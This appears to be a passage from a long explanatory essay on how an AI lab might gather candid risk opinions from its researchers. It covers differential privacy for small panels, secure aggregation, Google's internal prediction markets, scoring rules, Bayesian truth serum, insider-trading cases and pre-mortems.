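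Noisy counts can also be impossible, such as −0.8 people. The custodian can replace negative counts with zero without weakening the guarantee, since anyone could do the same to the published number. But this biases the results upward. If nobody is worried, half of all draws are negative, and replacing them with zero raises the average reported count from zero to 0.46 people. That is 1.5 percentage points for a panel of thirty and almost 8 for a team of six. Kao and Reiter therefore prefer agencies to release the raw noisy count, perhaps with an adjusted one beside it.

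### When the thirty are everyone

The noise would matter less if the thirty were a random sample from a large staff. Sampling error for a share of 40% would then be 8.9 points, and the privacy noise would raise the total error only to 9.9. Shoham and Ligett (2026) make this point more generally in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*. Privacy noise shrinks in proportion to the number of people, faster than sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of that number, so the noise does most harm in small samples, where estimates are already imprecise.

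That is less comforting here because the panel includes every safety researcher at the lab. An exact count would have no sampling error, so all the error in the published figure comes from the privacy protection.

Noise distorts comparisons between groups more than it distorts totals. Shoham and Ligett reanalyse a British trial from the 1940s of streptomycin against tuberculosis, in which 51 of 55 treated patients and 38 of 52 others survived. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of survival in the two groups, has a 95% confidence interval 14 units wide. Adding noise at ε = 1 widens it to an average of 1,101 units, because only four treated patients died and the noise can reduce such a small count to nearly zero. The interval for the ratio of the two survival rates widens only from 0.46 to 0.67 units. A lab that wants to know whether its safety researchers are more worried than its engineers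 should therefore choose the statistic before it chooses epsilon.

A stricter epsilon would leave almost no useful information in the published result. At ε = 0.1, the noise added to the panel's share has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Kao and Reiter found that even with 100 people, most intervals at that epsilon were between 40 and 65 points wide, arguably too wide to be useful.

### The price of not trusting anyone

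Dana can avoid trusting the custodian by flipping her coins before she answers. This satisfies the same definition with the same ε, but noise now enters the panel's results thirty times instead of once.

Each recorded answer is "yes" with a probability of either ¾ or ¼, so its variance is ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 either way. The share of recorded "yes" answers therefore has a standard deviation of √((3/16)/30), or 7.9 points. The formula that corrects for the coins divides by 2*p* − 1, which is ½, so the standard deviation doubles to 15.8 points. The 18 points given earlier for Warner's spinner also included the error from drawing thirty people at random, which doesn't arise when the thirty are the whole population.

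The noise in the panel's result is about 16 points with an untrusted custodian and about 4 with a trusted one. To reduce it to 4.3 points using coin flips, the lab would need about 407 safety researchers.

The coins work well with thousands of respondents. Evans, King and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially private survey research*, reanalysed the data from the survey of 2,655 Mississippi voters that had tested indirect questions against an official count. They found that they could identify more than a dozen respondents, and learn their answers about abortion, by comparing the published file with one public source. They did not look up the names, but they warned the original researchers and helped them share the data more safely. They then added noise to the answers, at ε = 0.5, as if each respondent's own device had done it. In the original data, men were 31 points more likely than women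 to report voting against the anti-abortion measure. The noisy estimates centred on the same figure over 1,000 repetitions.

### Four reports a year

The guarantee weakens with each report, because a manager can combine them. If each quarterly report can shift the manager's odds by up to a factor of 3, four reports can shift them by up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. A manager who began at even odds could end the year 98.8% sure that Dana is worried. The epsilons add, so four reports with an epsilon of ln 3 each have a total epsilon of 4 ln 3, which is ln 81. This rule is called composition, and it is why researchers speak of a privacy budget.

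The factor of 81 is a worst case. Suppose Dana is worried all year and her manager somehow knows how everyone else answered each time. A report multiplies his odds that she is worried by the full 3 only if the noise is positive, which happens half the time, so the chance that all four reports do this is one in sixteen. The geometric average of the four reports' combined effect is to multiply his odds by about 5.6, which would take him from 50% to 85%. Priya is less exposed than Dana because only one report contains her answer.

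To keep the factor at 3 for the whole year, the custodian has to split the budget equally among the four reports, giving each ε = (ln 3)/4, or 0.27. Noise is inversely proportional to epsilon, so its standard deviation quadruples to 5.1 people, or 17 percentage points. Readers could no longer tell whether opinion had changed between quarters, which is presumably what the four surveys were meant to show.

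One report a year would be much better. Even if nobody changed their mind, averaging the four noisy reports would leave an error of 8.6 points, while a single report with the whole budget would have an error of 4.3. The lab could still poll the panel every quarter and let the custodian warn the board privately if something changed.

Extra questions use up the budget just as extra reports do. A survey of ten yes-or-no questions with a total budget of ln 3 would put 43 points of noise on each. Dwork and Roth warn that too many accurate answers will destroy privacy whatever method the custodian uses to protect the data. Evans and colleagues therefore advise researchers to drop any question they don't expect to use.

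### Publishing a probability

Suppose the custodian asks instead for the probability that the release will contribute to a catastrophe. The researchers choose from six options:

| Option | People who chose it | People at or below it | Distance from 15 | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9.8% |
| 5% | 8 | 17 | 2 | 88.4% |
| 10% | 8 | 25 | 10 | 1.1% |
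| 20% | 3 | 28 | 13 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 30 | 15 | 0.1% |

The mean of these answers is 9.8%, and a third of that comes from the two people who said 50%. If they had said 10%, the mean would be 7.2%. The median is 5% in both cases.

The mean is difficult to protect for the same reason. If the form allows any probability, one person who switches from 0% to 100% moves the mean by 100/30, or 3.3 points. Hiding that change takes the same 4.3 points of noise as before, which is tolerable for a share of 40% but not for a risk of 5%. The custodian could count every answer above 20% as 20%, which would cut the noise to 0.9 points. But then the two most alarmed people on the panel would be counted the same as the three who said 20%, and a lab might particularly want to know about those two.

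Adding noise to the median wouldn't work well either, because in some sets of answers a single person can move it a long way. The exponential mechanism instead chooses one of the options at random, strongly favouring those near the middle. Humphries, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Error of Differentially Private Median Queries through Randomization Intervals*, describe the usual version. Let *R*(*y*) be the number of people whose answer is *y* or lower. The score of an option is

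*u*(*y*) = −|*R*(*y*) − *n*/2|,

and the custodian publishes *y* with a probability proportional to e^(ε*u*(*y*)/2).

With thirty people, an option's score is minus the distance between its figure in the table and 15. With ε = ln 3, each further step from 15 divides the option's weight by √3. Changing one person's answer changes any score by at most one, and so changes any weight by a factor of at most √3. The custodian divides each weight by the total of all the weights to get a probability, and that total can also change by a factor of up to √3. Together, the two changes can alter a probability by at most the permitted factor of 3, which is why the formula halves epsilon.

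Here the custodian publishes the true median 88% of the time, and an answer more than one option away from it only about 0.6% of the time. This works much better than publishing a noisy mean.

This accuracy depends on having few options and a fair number of people near the middle. Humphries and colleagues show that, with *N* options, the published value has probability 1 − β of being within (2/ε) × ln(*N*/β) places of the best available one. For β = 5%, that is about nine places with six options and about fourteen with all 101 whole percentages. Fourteen places rules out almost nothing on a panel of thirty. The limit is pessimistic, though. If the custodian offered every whole percentage and people answered as in the table, the published figure would be between 5% and 9% about 90% of the time.

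Readers will also want to know how far off the median might be. The custodian can publish an error range for a noisy count without using any of the privacy budget, because the size of the noise doesn't depend on the answers. The error in a median does depend on them, so publishing its range uses part of the budget. By default, Humphries and colleagues split the budget equally between the median and its error range. For the panel in the table, that would lower the chance of publishing the true median from 88% to 63%.

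Finding a median takes far more people without a trusted custodian than with one. *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (2025) compared methods that use randomised answers, and one established method had too few users to produce a meaningful median.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the published result, but it doesn't stop the custodian from reading Dana's answer before publication. Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* says that some versions of Viva Glint notify staff that a limited number of people at their company will have access to their identifiable responses. Noise in the published report wouldn't stop those people from reading those responses.

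Under the same notice, written comments appear word for word if at least ten people respond to a question. The custodian cannot usefully add Laplace noise to a paragraph about the mixed-language test. If the custodian publishes Dana's comment beside a protected percentage, the quasi-identifiers in the comment may still identify her.

Near-unanimous results are a subtler problem. If 29 of the 30 researchers are worried, the custodian will publish a number close to 29, and Dana's manager will conclude that she is almost certainly worried. The guarantee still holds, because he would have concluded the same if she had answered "no". Dwork and Roth compare this to a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study may raise a smoker's insurance premiums whether or not he took part. Similarly, the guarantee doesn't protect Dana if her manager reads the result and decides to replace the whole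 team.

The guarantee is also weaker for people who act together. If six friends agree to answer alike, the report can be up to 3⁶, or 729, times as likely if they all give one answer as if they all give the other. Because the panel's size is public, the guarantee protects Dana's answer but not the fact that she was on the panel.

### Hiding the answers from the custodian

Evans and colleagues list five places where a survey can add noise: the respondent's own coin or spinner, the respondent's device, the server as answers arrive, the server's output, and the researchers' results before publication. The noise protects respondents from everyone who handles the data after it is added, but until then they have to rely on ordinary security.

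A custodian could start the tally at a random Laplace value, say −1.3, add one for every "yes", and keep no individual answers. Anyone who broke in once would find only a noisy running total, and so would a court that subpoenaed the records afterwards. This would have removed much of the danger that the Belfast tapes posed. But someone who saw the tally just before and just after Dana voted could work out her answer, and a curious custodian could watch each answer come in.

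Secure aggregation hides individual answers from the custodian too. Suppose Dana and Sam are worried and each answer 1, while Lee isn't and answers 0. Each pair's devices agree on a secret random number, which one device adds to its answer and the other subtracts. Dana and Lee share 37, Dana and Sam share 82, and Lee and Sam share 15. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 100.

- Dana sends 1 + 37 + 82, which leaves 20.
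- Lee sends 0 − 37 + 15, which leaves 78.
- Sam sends 1 − 82 − 15, which leaves 4.

Each number looks random by itself. The three add up to 102, which leaves 2, the correct number of worried people.

This would still not have protected Priya, because the custodian would learn the exact totals, 12 and then 11. The devices have to add noise as well. Evans and colleagues describe a way for each device to add a small random amount so that the sum of the thirty amounts follows a whole-number version of the Laplace distribution. At ε = ln 3 the total has about 4 points of noise, which is roughly as accurate as the panel could get with a trusted custodian.

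The method has practical weaknesses. If Sam's phone fails after the devices have agreed on their numbers, the remaining numbers won't cancel out, and the total will be meaningless unless the software can repair it. Researchers who secretly cooperate with the custodian can subtract their own shares of the noise, leaving less to protect everyone else. A dishonest participant could send a 5 instead of a 1, and without further checks nobody would notice. Staff would also have to trust whoever wrote the software, though safety researchers at an AI lab are better able than most people to read the code.

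Shuffling is simpler. Each person's device applies a little randomised response, and an intermediary removes names and network addresses and shuffles the answers before passing them to the custodian. Because the custodian can't tell which answer is Dana's, her device can add less noise than it would need if the noise were her only protection.

Evans and colleagues plot this gain only for surveys of 2,500 people or more, but it is easy to calculate for thirty people giving yes-or-no answers. Suppose each device flips the answer one time in ten. Without shuffling, Dana's reported answer could change her manager's odds on her true answer by a factor of 9. The flips also add 6.8 points of noise to the panel's share. If 12 of the 30 are worried and the manager knows how the others really answered, the shuffled total changes his odds by a factor of more than 3 only about one or two times in a hundred.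 So shuffling gives most of the accuracy of a trusted custodian, but its guarantee occasionally fails. If the intermediary and the custodian pool their records, the factor for Dana returns to 9.

### Would a trusted outsider do better?

Differential privacy may be more elaborate than a panel of thirty needs. The lab could instead hire an outsider whom the researchers trust, let her read every answer and ask about the reasons, and have her publish one coarse statement a year, such as "between a third and two-thirds of the panel consider the release too risky". The researchers would understand that arrangement immediately, whereas few people outside the field know what ε = ln 3 means. The Laplace method needs a trusted custodian anyway. Nobody has shown that formal guarantees make people more candid. Evans and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and the German experiments in which detailed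 assurances made people suspicious suggest the opposite.

The objection is largely right for a panel this small. A good outsider can find out that Dana's 30% rests on a particular flaw, which no noisy total could convey. Publishing only once a year also leaves few totals that someone could subtract from one another to infer a person's answer.

A coarse figure can still reveal someone's answer. If 10 of 30 are worried, the outsider reports "between a third and two-thirds". If Priya then leaves and the figure becomes 9 of 29, or 31%, the report changes to "under a third", and her former colleagues can again conclude that she was worried. This would rarely happen, but when it did, she would have no protection.

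The outsider can prevent it with little loss of accuracy by adding Laplace noise to the count before choosing the band. With 12 of 30 worried, she would publish the wrong band only if the noise lowered the count below 10, which happens with probability ½ × 3⁻², or one in eighteen. An error near a boundary also matters little, because 9 worried researchers and 11 should probably lead to the same decision.

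The formal guarantee is more valuable in surveys with more people and questions, where no outsider could foresee every subtraction that might reveal someone's answer. In a survey of 1,000 staff with twenty yes-or-no questions and a total budget of ln 3, each published share would have only 2.6 percentage points of noise.

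## Google's internal prediction markets and paying for honest forecasts

Noise and trustworthy custodians make it safer to answer candidly, but they don't encourage anyone to think hard about the answer. An organiser can encourage that by paying people for being right. Google tried this with a prediction market, in which people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens. The price of a claim serves as a forecast.

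### What Google's staff traded

Google employees launched the market in April 2005. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) describes its first two and a half years. Each quarter, traders got an equal amount of play money, called Goobles, and 25 to 30 new questions, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a project would finish on time. Each question had two to five possible answers. A claim on the right answer paid one Gooble and the others paid nothing, so a price of 0.40 implied a probability of about 40%. Roughly 30% of the questions were for fun, including one on the quality of a *Star Wars* film.

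Of the 6,425 people with accounts, 1,463 made at least one trade. At the end of each quarter, Google converted Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or $25 to $100 per active trader.

Google showed prices on its intranet home page. Traders couldn't see who else was trading, but the researchers could look up where each trader sat, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*. The researchers also had data on people's projects, managers, email lists and native languages. The outside researchers saw ID numbers instead of names, but traders had confidentiality rather than anonymity, because a colleague with a seating plan could probably have identified almost anyone from where they sat.

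### Accuracy and optimism

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) compared markets at Google, Ford and a conglomerate it calls Firm X with forecasts from the firms' own experts. A 2013 draft of the paper names Firm X as Koch Industries, so the pseudonym does not hide the firm from anyone who reads the draft. The figures below come from that draft. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both forecasts were equally accurate.

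| Firm | Subject | Rival forecast | Market's mean squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Demand for its products | Derived from an expert's ranges | 27% lower | 0.00004 |
| Ford | Weekly sales of six vehicle lines | Company forecaster | 26% lower | 0.10 |
| Koch | Economic figures, several ranges | Derived from an expert's ranges | 8% lower | 0.002 |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a threshold | An expert's threshold | 9% lower | 0.002 |

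Ford's comparison is the fairest because its forecaster produced official figures that the company used to plan production. But the comparison covers only 13 weeks, and chance could explain the result. At Google, an expert such as the product manager only had to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and may not have tried very hard.

The Google comparison also leaves out the most biased questions, those about whether projects would finish on time. Across the company's markets, outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two answers, traders priced the good outcome at 46% on average, but it happened only about 20% of the time. The bias was 24 points for project deadlines, but for demand and product quality it was too small to distinguish from chance.

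New employees were more optimistic than others, as were people who worked on the project in question and their friends. Some may have been trying to impress management. But the bias also grew by about four points after a day when Google's shares rose 2%. This suggests that much of the optimism was sincere, since people's reasons for flattering a manager don't change with the daily share price. By September 2007 the bias had essentially disappeared. Experienced traders bet against it, and traders who did badly tended to drop out.

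### Bad news that people would bet on

At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive admitted that Google had failed for six consecutive quarters to hire the head of an important new project, and that traders had predicted this. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," the executive joked. Google changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. In another case, a manager investigated a project because the market price implied that it was late, and found glitches.

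Neither story shows that staff would have kept quiet without a market. After six missed targets, the hiring problem was already well known, and nobody ran the same questions with traders' names attached for comparison. The people closest to a project also bet too heavily on its success, while well-informed colleagues elsewhere corrected the price. Engineers outside Dana's team could not make the same correction for her safeguard if they had never seen the mixed-language test.

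Managers don't always want honest forecasts, either. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a high-profile debacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that executives may prefer vaguer measures of their performance or worry about creating inside information. Google ran no markets on projects that were too secret or on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. The economist Robin Hanson considers insider trading law a substantial barrier to wider use of these markets. A lab about to go public would have the same difficulty with a market on whether its next model is safe to release.

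### Neighbouring desks

Google's data also show that opinions spread between people who sit near each other. A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be the buyer when trading a claim if a colleague ten feet away held it. The effect faded with distance, and people on different floors traded no more alike than people in different cities. Google's staff moved desks about every 90 days, which let Cowgill and colleagues check whether the company had seated like-minded people together. People's trades matched those of their current and recent neighbours, but not those of their future ones.

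Thirty answers from one office therefore carry less information than thirty independent ones. If the errors of 30 colleagues had an average correlation of 0.2, averaging their forecasts would be only as accurate as averaging about four independent forecasts (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 4.4). The 0.2 is illustrative because the Google data measure how similarly colleagues traded, not how similar their errors were.

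### When honesty pays

Without a market, an organiser can pay each forecaster directly. The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the simplest proper scoring rule. If Dana reports a probability *p*, her score is (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she really believes the probability is *q*, she expects a score of

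*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports *q*. If she believes the probability is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 5% gives 0.2725, so the lie worsens her expected score by 0.0625.

Suppose the organiser deducts *R* dollars from her prize for each point of score. Compared with reporting 5%, reporting 30% raises the chance that management identifies and punishes her by *d*, and punishment would cost her *C*. Honesty beats 5% if

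0.0625 × *R* > *d* × *C*.

If she has $2 million in equity at risk, as Kokotajlo did, and *d* is one in a thousand, honesty costs her an expected $2,000, so it pays only if *R* is more than $32,000. If *R* is $100, she earns only $6.25 by being honest, which is more than the expected cost only if *d* is below one in 320,000.

Even $32,000 wouldn't get her to report 30%, because she can choose a number between 5% and 30%. If the expected cost of punishment rises steadily from nothing at 5% to $2,000 at 30%, her best report is 17.5%. She then loses $500 in expected prize money and $1,000 in expected punishment, a total of $1,500, compared with $2,000 if she reports either 5% or 30%. The rule squares the error, so a small lie loses her little prize money. The organiser would need an *R* of $400,000 to bring her report within one percentage point of 30%.

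Cutting the chance of identification to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the prize by ten, and is much cheaper. Rewards may be more useful against carelessness, which Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues found to be a problem with anonymous answers. But the organiser has to pay in proportion to the score. If only the best forecaster wins, people have a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts, because moderate ones rarely come first. Google's raffle avoided this because every Gooble bought the same chance of a prize.

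### A forecasting record can identify its owner

One good forecast may be luck, so grading forecasters depends on a long record under one name or pseudonym. That record reveals more about the forecaster with each question they answer.

Suppose 40 researchers each answer 20 questions under pseudonyms, choosing from six probabilities each time, and the file leaks. The manager of one researcher, Dana, remembers from meetings what she thought about three of the questions. If people chose among the six options equally often and independently, each of the other records would have a 1 in 216 chance of matching all three answers. There would then be an 83% chance that only Dana's record matches, which would let the manager read her other 17 answers. Colleagues often agree, which would make her record somewhat harder to identify, but the pattern of questions she skipped and the times she updated her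 forecasts would make it easier.

The custodian could give everyone a new pseudonym each quarter, much as Google gave its traders new accounts, but each record would then be too short to measure skill well. Payments could also identify people, since a bank transfer has a name on it. Randomised answers like the garment workers' would hide Dana's views, but they would also make her score depend partly on luck.

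### Why catastrophe questions break the rule

If Dana thinks that nobody will be around to pay her after a catastrophe, her reward depends only on the outcome in which no catastrophe happens. She then wants to minimise (1 − *q*)*p*², so her best report is 0%, whatever she believes.

A company could still pay for accurate forecasts of smaller disasters, but no lab will have enough possible disasters to ask about. If the true probability of each event is 8%, a forecaster who says 8% needs about 330 independent questions before she can expect to outscore one who says 2% by two standard errors.

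Long horizons also weaken the reward. To someone who discounts future money at 10% a year, $100 in ten years is worth $39 today, so the prize would have to be about 2.6 times as large to match an immediate $100. Meanwhile, the risk of being identified begins immediately, and the custodian has to protect the link between forecasts and people for ten years.

Staff can also influence the outcomes they forecast, a problem Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) analyse in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*. If Dana has put a 70% chance on testers defeating a safeguard, her score will be 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't, so she has a small financial reason not to fix it. Even if nobody manipulates the outcome, a warning may lead the company to prevent the failure, and the person who gave the warning then gets a bad score. Anyone who bet against Google's hiring goal in the seventh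 quarter lost, partly because earlier traders had been so pessimistic.

### Nearer events and conditional questions

An organiser can replace a distant outcome with an indicator that people can check soon. Ford ran markets on whether possible car features would interest a focus group, instead of waiting years for sales figures. Employees badly overrated features that had only lukewarm support among their colleagues, and Ford changed the format before anyone could tell whether they would learn. The focus groups gave a clear result, but if a lab asks whether testers will defeat a safeguard, someone still has to judge what the result implies about the chance of a catastrophe.

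An organiser might ask a conditional question such as "If we release this model in March, will anyone report a serious misuse by September?" If the company doesn't release the model, the organiser cancels the question and nobody wins or loses. Forecasters therefore have a reason to be honest about releases that go ahead, but their forecasts can mislead anyone deciding whether to release.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the chance of misuse is 20% with the flaw and 2% without it. Forecasters expect the company to run a test that finds any flaw, and to release the model only if the test is clean, so they should put the risk of misuse after release at 2%. If an executive reads this as a reason to skip the test and release the model now, the risk would be 11%. The organiser could avoid this problem by sometimes making the release decision at random, but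 no responsible lab would release a dangerous model that way.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed Bayesian truth serum, a way to score answers that nobody can check. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If *x* is the share of people who gave an answer, and *y* is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, the answer scores ln(*x*/*y*). Respondents get a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

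Suppose a lab asks its staff whether a release is too risky. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 40% do. A "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.20) = ln 2, or 0.69. A "no" scores ln(0.60/0.80) = ln 0.75, or −0.29.

This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone initially believes it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the lab is worried. A worried researcher should then give the higher figure a 75% chance, so she expects 50% to say yes. A colleague who isn't worried expects 33%. If everyone else is honest, both do best by telling the truth. The worried researcher can expect a score of 0.11 for "yes" and −0.19 for "no", while her colleague can expect −0.28 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no".

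Fear can still outweigh the reward. The worried researcher gains 0.30 points by being honest, so if honesty still has an expected cost of $2,000, the organiser has to pay her more than about $6,600 per point to make it worthwhile.

Prelec's proof also assumes a large group. With only sixteen people, as in Anthropic's first capability survey, each answer would change the share answering yes by about six percentage points, and if nobody said yes, the formula would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

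Dana is worried because of a test that most of her colleagues haven't seen, so her worry gives her no reason to think they are worried too. She may correctly expect "yes" to be rarer than people predict, in which case the truth serum would reward her for saying no. The method is better suited to opinions based on shared experience than to warnings that only one person can give.

### Asking psychologists about their own research

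Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a 2012 study of questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at US universities, and 2,155 (36%) responded. The survey asked about ten practices, from leaving out inconvenient measurements to inventing data.

The researchers promised to donate to charity for each respondent. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, according to an algorithm published in *Science*, and gave them a link to Prelec's paper. The control group heard nothing about truthfulness. Five of the ten practices show the range of results:

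| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive had more effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend, which suggests it could help with sensitive questions. Donations also let the organiser pay for honest answers without knowing who gave them, because the money goes to a charity. But the figures for falsifying data rest on a few dozen confessions at most, and nobody could check any of the answers. Respondents were also unlikely to work out their scores, so some may have been more honest simply because they believed an algorithm could catch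 them lying. AI researchers can read the formula, and might stop believing this after repeated surveys.

In 2016, Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz argued that some of the study's questions were ambiguous, and that the share of psychologists who have ever done something is a poor measure of how common it is. When they reworded the questions and asked German psychologists how often they did these things, they got much lower estimates. A lab could make the same mistake by asking, "Have you ever softened a risk assessment?" If each staff member has written fifty assessments and 40% of staff have softened exactly one, 40% will say yes even though fewer than 1% of the lab's assessments were softened.

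### Forecasting at AI companies and on expert panels

It is unclear whether any AI lab scores its own researchers' forecasts of risk. Google is the clearest example of an AI company with an internal prediction market. Its first market wound down after the founders left, and employees started another, Gleangen, in 2020. According to *Mantic Monday*, Gleangen used play money and a leaderboard, most of its questions were secret, and there was little sign that executives used it.

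Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) points out that internal markets at Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies were all small, and that more bettors make a market more accurate. That may not rule out a market for a few dozen safety researchers. Koch had only 57 traders and offered no cash prizes, yet its prices showed almost no bias. Its software took the other side of every trade, so nobody had to wait for a colleague willing to trade with them. However, Koch's traders forecast commodity prices and economic figures, and had no projects of their own to defend.

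Outside panels can include researchers from several companies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 experts and experienced forecasters. For outcomes too distant to check, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants can be paid quickly this way, but someone like Dana would earn less if her forecast reflected evidence the others lacked. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

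In 2025 the institute began a longer-running panel on AI that includes employees of AI companies. It publishes results for groups such as industry experts and economists. To track how individuals change their minds, it has to link each person's forecasts over time, so panellists depend on confidentiality or a pseudonym. Group medians reveal little about any one panellist, but a quoted explanation could identify a lab employee.

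### Staff who bet on what they know

Public prediction markets offer lab employees far more money than Google's raffle did, and have already led to prosecution and dismissal. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to make about $1.2 million on the betting site Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The law firm Debevoise describes it as the first such case against an employee of a public company (*DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge*, 2026). Google said the tool he used was open to all employees (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). The allegations are unproven, and in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused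 of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI hasn't said who the employee was or what the bets were about. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on events involving OpenAI, based on each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from trading records without names, though this doesn't prove who owned the accounts.

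These cases would make a lab's lawyers nervous about an internal market. If staff can see that colleagues put a 70% chance on a delayed release, any of them could use that information to bet on Polymarket. The lab could hide the price from everyone except the board, but traders could not then learn from one another, and the lab might as well have them send sealed forecasts to a custodian.

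## Pre-mortems and internal review of a risk report

A lab's board would learn from a sealed forecast how worried Dana is, but not what she thinks will go wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem to bring out such specific concerns while a team can still change its plan.

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps of a pre-mortem. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out a different reason until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

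In a pre-mortem the leader asks for flaws, so people look bad if they have none to offer, whereas in an ordinary meeting someone who lists flaws can look like an opponent of the project. McDermott (2023) remembers feeling pressure to "say something insightful" in a pre-mortem Klein led when she was a new graduate. Twenty years later, in a class she took with him, Klein first just asked for comments on a plan, and nobody spoke. The pressure to be insightful could also lead people to invent disasters to seem clever, though this does less harm than exaggeration in a survey because nobody has to assign the disasters a probability.

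Klein's version offers no confidentiality, because people read their reasons aloud in front of the project manager. Dana could say she was only doing the exercise, but a manager who heard her describe a failed safeguard in detail would probably conclude she believed it.

Speaking openly can also help, though. In one of Klein's examples of a pre-mortem, a team was planning software for military air-campaign planners. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run. The algorithm's developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. But Klein chose this example to illustrate his method, and we can't know what an ordinary second meeting would have revealed.

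### More reasons, better reasons, better decisions

Klein, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writes that people get 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

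Suppose Dana's team thinks of ten ways a release could fail, four of which are real dangers. Thinking of 30% more would give them thirteen. If the three extra ones are far-fetched, the team has more to read but has found no new dangers.

Even the increase in quantity may depend on what the pre-mortem is compared with. When 72 people reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, a pre-mortem did not produce significantly more reasons than asking for the worst case. It did produce more when 82 people reviewed a complex, unfamiliar plan.

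Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They asked 178 university students to use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu outbreak. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found that confidence fell among 53 students considering how a university should respond to a possible security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment tested whether its plan would have worked.

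The best evidence that pre-mortems produce better reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members scored the answers without knowing which method a team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also more often found the unlikely but disastrous problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. The experiment is closer to a lab's situation than a student survey is. But 101 people make at most 25 teams, and members of a team influence one another, so the effective sample was smaller than 101.

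Showing that pre-mortems lead to better decisions is harder. In one set of field exercises, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed tasks. Teams that used a pre-mortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military method of checking a plan, and took no longer.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results. Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but no more likely to take steps such as doing research or revising a prediction. It also made them more inclined to blame bad luck, the weather and other things outside their control.

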